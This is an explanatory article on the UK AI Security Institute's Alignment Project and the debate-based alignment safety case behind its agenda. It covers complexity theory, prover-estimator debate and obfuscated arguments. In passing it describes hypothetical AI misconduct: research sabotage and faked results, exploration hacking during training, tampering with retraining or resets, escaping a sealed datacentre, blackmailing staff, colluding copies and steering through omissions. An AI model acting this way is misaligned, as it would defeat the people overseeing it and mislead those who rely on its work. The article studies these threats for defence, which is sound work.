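# The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and its research agenda for theorists

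## What is the Alignment Project, and what does its agenda ask for?

The Alignment Project is an international fund for research on AI alignment, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, defines alignment as the work of building AI systems that pursue the goals people give them and do not behave in harmful or unplanned ways. When the fund opened on 30 July 2025, AISI also published an agenda, a list of research questions arranged by academic discipline. Many of the questions are mathematical, and AISI wrote them partly for people who had never worked on AI safety.

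The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began as the Frontier AI Taskforce and took its present form at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit of 2023, according to AISI's *Apply to join AISI*. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding a year. Its best-known work is testing the most powerful AI models before companies release them. AISI is not a regulator, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

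The fund held over £15 million at launch. Its backers, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, the AI company Anthropic and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. The advisory board, which gives an idea of the intended audience, included machine-learning researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, as well as Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who helped invent the theory of interactive proofs, and Andrea Lincoln, who works on computational complexity.

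*UK AISI's Alignment Team*, from May 2025, explains why the AI Security Institute's alignment team sought help from mathematicians. The team planned to take a proposal for aligning AI, write it out as a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting) and look for gaps in the argument. It expected many of the gaps to be well-defined problems in existing fields, which specialists could work on in parallel without mastering the whole argument. The team thought the problems already known could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

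Lau and Irving give a further reason in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a write-up of a keynote that Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, gave in October 2025. They estimate that alignment has received a few thousand person-years of work so far, most of it on a handful of approaches, and note that single ideas have transformed other subjects. Public-key cryptography, for instance, rests on the observation that some mathematical operations are easy to perform but hard to reverse. A newcomer with different methods might find an idea of that kind for alignment. But this example was chosen because it succeeded, and theoretical computer science also has problems that have resisted fifty years of effort. Lau and Irving allow for this possibility, arguing that governments would want to know if alignment proves to be fundamentally hard.

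Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against AISI becoming a research funder because they fear that paying for outside research would overstretch its technical staff.

### Two challenges, eleven disciplines

A project qualifies under the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* if it addresses either of two challenges. The first is to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt them. The second is to design AI systems that do not attempt such actions. The Alignment Project labels these challenges "AI Control" and "AI Alignment" in its post on the web forum LessWrong.

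For an AI agent that maintains a bank's software, control would mean denying it access to the payment keys and having a second model and a human inspect each change it makes, so that an attempted theft fails. Alignment would mean training the agent so that it never tries to steal. Control can work on a system that nobody trusts, but it depends on inspectors who can recognise a harmful change.

The agenda has eleven parts, which run roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has them in this order:

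1. Information theory and cryptography
2. Computational complexity theory
3. Economic theory and game theory
4. Probabilistic methods
5. Learning theory (the mathematics of what a system can learn from data)
6. Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning (training by reward)
7. Cognitive science
8. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model)
9. Benchmark design and evaluation
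10. Methods for post-training and elicitation (shaping a model after its initial training, and drawing out what it can do)
11. AI control

The same difficulty can appear at both the theoretical and empirical ends of the list. The agenda asks complexity theorists what a weak judge could verify in principle. Near the empirical end, the AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for tests of AI performance on tasks that people lack the expertise, money or time to evaluate.

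Some parts of the agenda are far more detailed than others, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) asks readers not to take this as a ranking. It says much of the difference comes from what AISI and its collaborators had already worked on. On LessWrong, the Alignment Project said that many of the alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate (both explained below). The long list of questions about debate is therefore evidence of AISI's own expertise, but only weak evidence that debate is the most promising approach.

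### The bet on proofs

The AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* says that high assurance will require formal guarantees as well as empirical observation. A formal guarantee is a theorem of the form "if these conditions hold, training by this method gives a system with this property". An impossibility result is a theorem that no method of a certain kind can work, so researchers don't need to try methods of that kind.

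AISI compares what it is looking for to entropy, the quantity that Claude Shannon put at the centre of information theory in 1948. Before Shannon, "how much information is in this message?" was a vague question. Entropy gave it a number. If a source produces symbols with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. Shannon proved that no lossless code can use fewer bits per toss than this on average, and that codes exist which come as close to it as one likes. One definition therefore produced a guarantee and an impossibility result together. AISI suspects that some intuitive concepts in AI security would be as fruitful if somebody formalised them. "Suspects" is its own word, and the comparison is a hope about where to look.

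The case for theory depends more on doubts about experiments. In May 2025, the AI Security Institute argued that experiments on current models may provide too little evidence about much stronger ones, while formally verifying an entire AI system may be too hard. Its alignment team aimed for something in between, which it called asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training process produces the specified behaviour if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. Researchers would then need experiments to show that real training comes close enough to meeting the proof's conditions.

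How much one values this depends on how far one expects good behaviour to carry over from today's systems to stronger ones. Irving, who has since left AISI to co-found the research organisation Resolution, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had disagreed about this when both worked at OpenAI. As Irving recalls, Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew. Irving expected this to break down somewhere above human level, where no existing data apply. His interviewer objected that more capable models also generalise better. Irving agreed that this may be so, but said nobody should rely on it as heavily as people do now. A mathematical model is useful here because the stronger systems don't exist yet, so experiments can't settle the disagreement in advance.

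On 8 August 2025, within days of the launch, Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, advertised the fund on a forum for users of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Shreyas Srinivas replied, "Curious. Why complexity theory?" Irving answered with two links to the agenda.

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, such as time and memory. Supervising a powerful AI system is a problem of scarce resources because a judge with little time has to reward the work of a system that can do far more. Complexity theorists have studied a similar arrangement since the 1980s, in which a weak verifier questions a strong and possibly lying prover. They have proved that the verifier can check answers well beyond anything it could work out alone. Their theorems assume limits on computing power and little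 else about how a machine works, so they can apply to machines that nobody has built. However, the theorems don't address whether training a neural network will find the strategies they describe. Lau and Irving accept this limitation and compare such models to the physicist's spherical cow, a deliberately false simplification that has to be checked against real training afterwards.

### Reward, misalignment and oversight

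In training by reward, a language model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the billions of numbers in the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Most AI companies fine-tune their models on human preferences in roughly this way, according to the AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory*. Suppose a model writes two summaries of a medical paper and a rater prefers the second. Training then makes summaries like the second more likely, whether the rater liked it for its accuracy or its confident tone.

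Misalignment is a gap between what the developers intended and what the system pursues or does. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at the AI company DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained Sparrow to answer factual questions without racist remarks, and later trained it to write poetry. It still answered questions politely, but it was quite willing to write racist poems. Such poems do limited damage, but AISI is concerned about systems that pursue a harmful course of action on their own, outside human control.

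Scalable oversight is the problem of giving correct training feedback on work that humans cannot judge efficiently. If a model writes 100,000 lines of code and a programmer has one afternoon to check them, a high score means only that the programmer found no flaw, so training will favour code whose flaws are hard to find. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a limited judge decides which of them gets the reward.

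### Games and equilibria

Debate is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is another, if the loser of each round pays the winner £1. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time, and both average zero. If one of them instead plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, the opponent can play paper every round, win half the rounds, lose a quarter, and gain an average of 25 pence a round.

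Designers of debate want rules under which honesty is the equilibrium strategy. Proving that they have found such rules would not be enough to guarantee safety, because the proof describes players who have reached the equilibrium. The AI Security Institute notes that the safety guarantee holds only if training gets sufficiently close to that equilibrium.

The AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* distinguishes the best strategies for players with unlimited computation from those for players with limited computation. In chess, two players with unlimited computation would know the result before the first move, since either one side can force a win or both can force a draw. Nobody knows which is true, and human players win by steering their opponents into positions too complicated for them. A dishonest debater could try the same tactic.

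### Polynomial time, NP and PSPACE

The University of Liverpool's *Computability and computational complexity theory* describes complexity theory as the classification of problems by resources such as time and space (memory). Theorists measure how resource use grows with the size of the input, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists usually use polynomial time as the formal criterion for whether an algorithm is feasible.

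Suppose someone has a list of 100 large numbers and wants to know whether some of them add up to exactly a given target. An algorithm that takes n² steps for n numbers would need 10,000 steps. Trying every selection would take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 40 trillion years at a billion attempts per second. Faster methods exist, but nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time on every such list.

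Checking a proposed solution is easy, however. If a friend picks out 37 of the numbers and claims that they sum to the target, you only have to add them up. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that anyone can check in polynomial time.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In the board game Hex, for example, two players take turns placing stones on an n by n board, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Deciding whether the player to move can force a win from a given position is a problem in PSPACE. The player can force a win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further winning move, and so on until the game ends. Nobody knows of any short piece of evidence for this in general, because a winning plan needs a response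 to every possible reply. But a computer can explore one line of play at a time and reuse its memory for the next, and no line is longer than n² moves, so polynomial memory is enough. Debate also alternates between claims and replies, which is why PSPACE keeps appearing in debate theory.

Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time belongs to NP, and every problem in NP belongs to PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe that these three classes are all different, but nobody has proved it.

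### Provers, verifiers and oracles

The friend with the 37 numbers is a prover, and the person who adds them up is a verifier. The AI Security Institute describes scalable oversight as the question of whether a trusted verifier with limited computing power can learn to solve tasks by interacting with a stronger prover that it does not trust.

Interaction with a prover can make a verifier nearly certain of a fact that he cannot see for himself. Suppose a colour-blind verifier has two balls that look identical to him, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in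 a million. The test therefore has what theorists call completeness (an honest prover can succeed) and soundness (a dishonest prover almost always fails).

Checking an AI system's research advice eventually requires a human to judge whether a statement is true or an argument is reasonable, because there is no test as clean as a hidden coin toss. Theorists represent that human in a proof as an oracle, a black box that answers questions of a fixed kind in a single step. They ignore how the box works and count the questions. For example, if an oracle can tell you whether a hidden number between 1 and 1,000,000 is greater than any number you name, 20 questions are enough to find it, because each answer halves the range.

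In the theory of debate, the human judgement oracle represents a person who answers single questions, such as whether a summary of one paragraph is fair. The protocol can consult this person only a limited number of times, so theorems can measure human effort by the number of questions asked. The simplest version assumes that the person's answers are right, but the AI Security Institute lists systematic human error among the major unsolved problems of debate.

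## What safety argument were the questions meant to complete?

Many of the agenda's questions began as gaps in a single argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how an AI company might one day argue that its system is safe because of how the company trained it. The paper came out in May, nearly three months before the fund opened. All four authors worked at AISI, and they say that writing down the argument gave them the basis for the alignment part of AISI's research agenda.

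Engineers have long written safety cases for machinery that can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Each case holds only for its stated setting, so a case for a lift in an office block would not cover the same lift in a mine.

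The simplest safety case for an AI system is an argument that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. Once a system has that ability, the company has to argue from control or from alignment. Researchers had already sketched inability and control cases. Buhl and colleagues describe their sketch as the first detailed one for alignment, and the first to rely mainly on theory about training rather than test results.

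The paper lays the argument out as a tree. The claim at the top splits into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. The tree also shows defeaters beside the evidence, which are possible facts that would make the evidence worthless or insufficient. If the claim is that a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry and the evidence is a load test, one defeater is that the steel turns brittle in winter and the engineers ran the test in July. The paper is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. Some boxes in the tree describe a proof or experiment that somebody would have to produce, and a few are blank.

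### An AI researcher in a sealed datacentre

The sketch concerns an AI company that uses a language model to do AI research. The model is slightly better than humans at this work. A typical task is to work out how a program that operates a computer should store its recent context. Buhl and colleagues expect such tasks to take a person 5 to 15 days, not counting the time to run experiments. They exclude questions that involve value judgements, partly because they expect human judges to be less biased about technical ones. The main danger they consider is research sabotage, such as the model faking the results of an experiment so that the company adopts a safety technique that doesn't work.

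The company runs two copies of the model. One, called an "oracle", answers questions. It helps staff brainstorm and plan research but cannot run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. The other is an agent in an offline datacentre. Staff send it a question and leave it alone for perhaps 12 hours. In that time it can use the machines in any way and do as much work as a human would in one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre.

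The detailed argument covers only the agent. The oracle would need its own argument because it talks to staff all day and could persuade them, blackmail them or make them too reliant on it. The company would also have to show that the two copies can't secretly work together.

### Claim 1: training has reached an approximate equilibrium

After training the model by debate, the company has to show that the debaters got close to the equilibrium, where honesty is meant to be the best strategy. Training makes small adjustments, so it settles when none of them would increase either debater's reward, even though a very different strategy might. The argument requires a global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much from any change of strategy, however large.

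Part of the evidence would be a proof that a suitable pair of debaters exists and doesn't need an impractical amount of computation. Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, in which a prover (Alice) offers subclaims and an estimator (Bob) assigns them probabilities. They require that Bob's computation exceed Alice's by at most a polynomial factor. The company would also check that further training brings diminishing returns and that the model's answers look reasonable.

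It is harder to show that training can find the right equilibrium in a realistic time. The paper cites fast algorithms for certain games in which one player moves first and the other responds, but it describes this evidence as weak. Those algorithms work on games small enough to write out in a table, and a debate in English is too large for that. The safety argument could fail if a model has learned things that it can't easily argue for. An experienced researcher can often tell that an experiment will fail long before they can explain why, and spelling out that kind of knowledge step by step might take an enormous argument.

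Buhl and colleagues think training is most likely to go wrong through exploration hacking, where a model avoids good actions during training so that they are never reinforced. They call this ranking "mostly a hunch". To rule out exploration hacking, the company would need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward, and nobody knows how to get a robust one. They assume the model isn't capable enough to pose a more exotic threat, which is using knowledge of the training process to manipulate it.

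The four authors are optimistic because an exploration guarantee is a fairly well-defined target. It doesn't require a definition of "scheming", for instance. A commenter on the version UK AISI posted online objected that a guarantee strong enough for every case would contain most of the difficulty of alignment. Both may be right, because a clearly stated problem can still be hard. But if the commenter is right, this claim moves much of the problem into the guarantee without solving it.

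### Claim 2: at equilibrium, few answers are wrong

The company must next show that a model at the equilibrium gives wrong answers at most a small fraction, ε′, of the time. People can't judge the answers efficiently, so the company can't show this by marking them. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary computation, M, which generates every possible argument and counterargument and runs a simulated human judge on every path.

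If each claim splits into ten subclaims and the argument is six levels deep, M has a million endpoints to put to the judge. A debate follows only one path, so the judge assesses one endpoint. The hope is that strong debaters foresee how each line of argument would go, so that the result on one path shows who would have won if they had explored them all. Similarly, you can learn something about which of two Go players is better from a single game, although they try only a tiny share of the possible moves.

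The company would therefore need a proof that debate gives nearly the same results as M. The results would differ on obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find, because M would expose the flaw and the debate would not.

The safety argument would also need reasons to believe that M is usually right. One reason for doubt is that a word can change its meaning halfway through an argument. Suppose one subclaim is that a model is robust, meaning that it passes the standard tests, and another is that robust models are safe, where "robust" means able to withstand any attack. Each subclaim looks fine alone, so a judge who sees only one won't notice the change in meaning. Cross-examination, a feature of some earlier debate protocols, catches this kind of inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not.

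Human judges are another weak point, because their random mistakes should cancel out during training but their systematic ones won't. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. Judging is also slow, so the company would train a model to simulate the judges and would have to show that the model doesn't misrepresent them.

Finally, training reaches only an approximate equilibrium, so debate reproduces a slightly distorted M. The argument therefore needs stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims do not greatly change the conclusion. The paper leaves the evidence for stability blank. According to the paper, prover-estimator debate gives no answer to an unstable question, so instability would make the system less useful but not dishonest. That is reassuring about safety, but a company will be tempted to replace a research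 assistant that declines most questions.

### Claim 3: errors stay rare in deployment

A model that behaves well in training may behave worse afterwards, either because the questions change or because it was faking good behaviour. Buhl and colleagues propose to deal with both problems by never stopping the training. The company puts every answer from the oracle and every action by the agent through a debate, and retrains the model at regular intervals. The error rate may then rise a little above ε′, but it should stay below some higher limit, ε.

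The evidence here is mostly about engineering. The company has to show that it retrains the model often enough and that updates reach every copy. An obvious defeater is that the agent can do what it likes inside the datacentre, so it might interfere with its own retraining. A co-author conceded in the online discussion that the paper hadn't emphasised this enough.

### Claim 4: the setting tolerates the remaining errors

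Buhl and colleagues assume that the model is as hostile as its training allows and that every remaining error does as much damage as it can. The company must then show that serious sabotage takes at least some number of bad actions, Z, and that the agent can't take that many in one session.

To raise Z, the company trains a "checker" version of the model to debate the finished paper, and uses the paper only if it passes all n debates. If a false paper had a one in ten chance of passing each debate, and the debates were independent, one in a thousand false papers would pass three debates. The debates would not be independent if the same weakness in the judges let the paper pass every time.

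The paper says the rest of the claim is straightforward to support with a calculation from the error rate, the number of actions and Z. Suppose a session has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and sabotage takes ten bad actions. The agent makes one error per session on average, and if errors fall at random, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. But a hostile agent has no reason to spread its errors at random. It could behave perfectly for nine sessions and make ten errors in the tenth, with the same average. The calculation therefore needs a limit on errors in each session, not just on the average.

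Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from building up a plan over several sessions. But the agent might tamper with the reset, or copies of the same model might arrive at the same plan without communicating. Continued training could make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions. The agent might also mislead staff over a long period using only true statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win honestly and still choose its arguments to serve another aim.

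One author, replying to comments online, agreed that this claim is the weakest part of the sketch and called it a stopgap while the team worked on the rest.

### What delay costs

The last two claims rely on a result about systems that learn on the job. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose essay *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021) introduced the idea, calls a setting low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a setting, a company can correct a system before its mistakes add up. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with what an aligned system would have achieved, to

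O(r·k·√T)

where r is the largest loss from one decision, k is the delay before retraining (measured in decisions) and T is the total number of decisions. The O means that the formula ignores constant factors. The product r·k is roughly the damage that the system can do before anyone corrects it. The square root reflects the fact that a learner makes fewer mistakes as it goes along. A hundred times as many decisions lead to only ten times the loss.

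Suppose that r is one millionth of everything at stake and that the system makes a million decisions, so that doing the greatest possible harm each time would destroy everything. If the company retrains after a delay of 200 decisions, the bound is 0.000001 × 200 × 1,000 = 0.2, or a fifth of the total. With a delay of 20 decisions, it falls to 0.02. The argument needs low stakes because, if one decision could lose a thousandth of the total, the bound would be 20 times everything at stake even with the shorter delay, and so would guarantee nothing.

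Christiano gets the bound by measuring the loss from each decision as if the system would behave perfectly from then on. An actual fifth decision followed by perfect behaviour has the same outcome as a perfect sixth decision in the same situation, so these middle terms cancel when the losses are added, leaving the difference between a perfect history and the real one. The total loss is therefore a sum of losses on single decisions, and learning theorists already have theorems that limit such sums.

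Those theorems require a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl. The loss for neural networks isn't convex, and Christiano doesn't claim a proof for them. He argues that if training can't find the best possible model, this handicaps the aligned system in the comparison as much as the real one. That argument seems plausible and gives a reason to look for a theorem, but it can't replace one.

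The bound also assumes that the training reward is perfect, and debate has an error rate of ε′. Buhl and colleagues allow for this by adding a second term:

O(r·k·√T + r·ε′·T)

In the example, the second term equals ε′, so an error rate of 1% adds 0.01 to the 0.02, but this term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. At four million decisions both terms are 0.04, and after that the errors in the reward add more than the delay does. Faster retraining doesn't help with those errors, because the company would only be training on the same mistaken reward more often.

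### Who could fill the gaps

In his April 2025 talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) said that AISI wanted to fund as many attempts to close each gap as possible. The gaps divide among disciplines roughly as follows.

| Claim | What is missing | Who might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | Proof that training can find the equilibrium; evidence against exploration hacking | Learning theorists, interpretability researchers |
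| At equilibrium, few answers are wrong | A protocol that provably matches M; a way to limit judges' systematic errors | Complexity theorists, cognitive scientists |
| Errors stay rare in deployment | A loss bound that holds for neural networks | Learning theorists |
| The setting tolerates the remaining errors | A realistic value for Z; protection against harm that builds up from innocent-looking outputs | AI control researchers, game theorists, cryptographers |

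Game theory and cryptography are relevant because of a problem Pfau described in the talk. A model might give a company hundreds of good answers and still steer it, for example by never mentioning one promising line of research. No single answer would be wrong, so debate would not penalize any of them. Pfau suggested training the model in a game against an opponent that looks for such patterns, until no test in some limited class can distinguish the model's choices among equally good answers from random ones. Cryptographers call this property pseudorandomness and have studied it for decades.

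Pfau also argued that the same subproblems would remain if debate were replaced with another method of scalable oversight. This is largely true of exploration hacking and of the problems in deployment, so work on them would keep its value if debate failed. The value of proofs that a particular debate protocol matches M depends more on debate succeeding.

### How strong is the argument?

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques and that developers need much better ones before they can rely on it. In the online version they add that they aren't confident its flaws can be fixed. They suggest combining it with other arguments, such as tests of the model's behaviour or studies of its internals, so that the whole case might hold even if each part is flawed. This works only if the parts have different flaws, and a model that can hide its abilities in training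 may be able to hide them in a test too.

They also doubt that the most dangerous systems will ever work in low-stakes settings. When a single action can be catastrophic, retraining the system afterwards is too late. One reply is that an early system in a sealed datacentre could do alignment research that makes later systems safer. They also have some ideas for extending the argument.

One option is to train on proposed actions instead of completed ones. The model suggests many actions, debate evaluates them, and the company trains the model on the results before letting it act. Bad suggestions then do no harm. Buhl and colleagues think this might keep the error rate down in a high-stakes setting, but it would only partly solve the problem of tolerating errors, because a single bad action can still be fatal if it is carried out.

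The authors also hope that work on the first two claims will help with the others. For example, a method developed to detect exploration hacking by finding situations in which a model would behave badly could also supply training data that resembles deployment. They suggest too that a model with a provably low error rate is probably not malicious, and that judges may be least likely to miss the worst errors. These guesses are much more optimistic than the worst-case assumption in their fourth claim.

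There is some theoretical reason to think that guarantees are possible even when some mistakes are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents an algorithm for this setting, in which a learner can ask a mentor for help and apply the advice to similar situations. The learner's total loss and number of questions both grow more slowly than time does. However, this result depends on the mentor giving good advice, and scalable oversight is about work where human advice may be wrong.

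### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, safety-assurance researchers at the University of York, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. Their preprint lists the debate sketch as an example. In established practice, they write, engineers start by identifying hazards, then remove or reduce each one, record the risk that remains and have a responsible person decide whether to accept it. They keep the safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired. The argument in AI safety cases, by contrast, tends to be that a finished model is safe to release because its developers couldn't find anything wrong with it. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests.

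This last complaint doesn't fit the debate sketch very well. The sketch's main evidence concerns how the company trains the model, and that training continues for as long as the model is in use. Feakins and colleagues include debate in their example of a good safety argument, as a measure developers could take during training, and cite Buhl and colleagues for it. Their diagram has an X where the measured benefit would go, and the sketch provides no value for it because it reports no experiments.

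The complaint about hazards is stronger. Buhl and colleagues start with a training method and don't reach the hazards until the fourth claim, where they name three (research sabotage, malicious code and the agent's escape from the datacentre) but work through only the first. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also notes that safety engineers commonly list hazards first. If Buhl and colleagues had done so, they might have given more space to the risk that an agent tampers with its own retraining, which one of them later said they had underplayed.

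Feakins and colleagues also dislike dividing a safety case into parts, such as a separate case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* suggests that AI researchers are closer to normal practice on this point, since engineers typically use safety cases for components within a larger case for the whole application. An argument about the agent alone could be one of these component cases, but nobody has written the larger case.

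The York researchers' broadest criticism is that if AI researchers abandon the established methods, they can't cite the record of nuclear power and aviation as a reason to write safety cases. Buhl and colleagues, however, write theirs to find out what research is missing. A blank box in the argument helps with that, and many of the agenda's questions came from such boxes. A company using the argument to justify deploying a system would need everything the York researchers ask for, including a decision about how much risk is acceptable and a person accountable for it.

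## Why were the earlier debate protocols not enough?

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch needs a debate protocol in which honesty remains the best strategy for debaters with realistic limits on their computing power. The original 2018 protocol and a 2020 extension assume debaters with unlimited computing power. A 2023 protocol works for debaters with realistic limits, but requires them to write out every step of their argument.

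### Debaters with unlimited computing power

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the original game. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. Suppose the systems, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has stopped defending Alaska. This rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument.

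The protocol depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an assumption to test in each setting. To see what debate could achieve in principle, they replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. If one AI system gives this judge an answer with evidence, the judge can handle problems in NP. Further statements extend the question the judge can settle to "is there a claim such that, for every reply, there is a further claim...", as in the game of Hex. With a polynomial number of statements, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE.

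In a recursive debate, the debaters split a claim into smaller claims and continue with only one of them. For example, Alice might claim that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice has to say how many of her seven primes are below 8. She says four, which is true, so she must claim three between 8 and 15. Bob challenges that range, which contains only two.
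2. Alice claims one prime between 8 and 11 and two between 12 and 15. Bob challenges the range from 12 to 15.
3. Alice claims that one of 12 and 13 is prime, and one of 14 and 15. Bob challenges the claim about 14 and 15.
4. Alice has to choose, and says that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

If Alice had told the truth, every count would have been right and Bob would have had nothing to challenge. Each round halves the range, so 200 rounds are enough for all the numbers below 2²⁰⁰. The judge still only has to do some addition and check one number.

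However, Bob has to know which half contains the lie. For the numbers below 2²⁰⁰, the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far too many for any real computer. Their theorem avoids this problem because they assume both debaters have unlimited computing power. They call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

Complexity theorists had also assumed computationally unlimited provers long before anyone proposed debate for AI. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, trace this work back to Chandra and others, who in 1981 studied arguments between unlimited provers that a polynomial-time judge can check. In 1997, Feige and Kilian showed that two competing provers could settle PSPACE problems in fewer rounds than anyone had managed with a single prover. The assumption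 is natural for studying only what a weak judge can verify, but it is less suitable for a theory of training, because a company has limited computing power to train the debaters.

### Cross-examination

A dishonest debater can make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes their remedy, cross-examination. The protocol saves a copy of a debater each time she makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. A dishonest debater must therefore settle all the details in advance, or her own copies may contradict her.

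Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. Suppose a short rule describes a map with 2²⁰⁰ countries, and Alice falsely claims that three colours are enough to give every pair of neighbours different colours. In an ordinary debate, she can wait until Bob names a border and then give the two countries different colours. Under cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice for the colour of one country and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. Neither copy knows which border he chose, so they have to use a colouring that Alice fixed in advance. Every such colouring gives some pair of neighbours the same colour, and Bob can prove Alice wrong by finding one.

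Debate with cross-examination can solve every problem in NEXP, the class of problems for which a yes answer has evidence that a computer can check in exponential time. This class contains PSPACE. The evidence, like the colouring of the map, can be far too long to write down.

But Bob still needs unlimited computing power to find the right border. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust debate only on problems in a much smaller class called MA. MA is like NP, except that the checker can toss coins and may occasionally be wrong.

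Barnes and Christiano also switched to a logarithmic score. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. The claim turns out to be true 98 times in 100, and each time the dishonest debater seems to have given the better answer. Under the logarithmic score, she gains about 0.03 points on the honest debater each time the claim is true but loses about 7.6 each time it is false, so after 100 debates she is about 12 points behind.

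### Obfuscated arguments

When Barnes and Christiano tried debate with people, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. They illustrate the problem with prime numbers. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a version with many subclaims.

If N is a 617-digit product of two large secret primes, a computer can quickly show that N isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, if 15 were prime, 2¹⁴ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 15. It leaves 4, so 15 isn't prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5. N is so large that nobody knows a feasible way to find its factors with an ordinary computer.

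Alice claims that N is prime. If it weren't, one of its prime factors would be smaller than √N. So she splits the numbers from 2 to √N into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. She chooses the ranges so that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor would be equally likely to be in any of them.

Bob knows that exactly one of the million claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he could pick the right range, then the right part of that range, and so on, he would end up with the factor itself, so finding the lie is as hard as factoring N. If he guesses, he will almost certainly pick a true claim, and Alice will win. Alice doesn't know the factors either, so this strategy takes her very little computation.

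The earlier theorems are correct but give no protection here, because they assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and such a debater would factor N. Cross-examination doesn't help because Alice's copies all say that there is no factor in the range, so they never contradict each other.

If Bob could win just by arguing that there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct proof. The judge would struggle to tell a correct proof from a false one, because almost every step in the false one is right too. If the judge checks 1,000 of Alice's million claims at random, the chance of finding the one false claim is one in a thousand.

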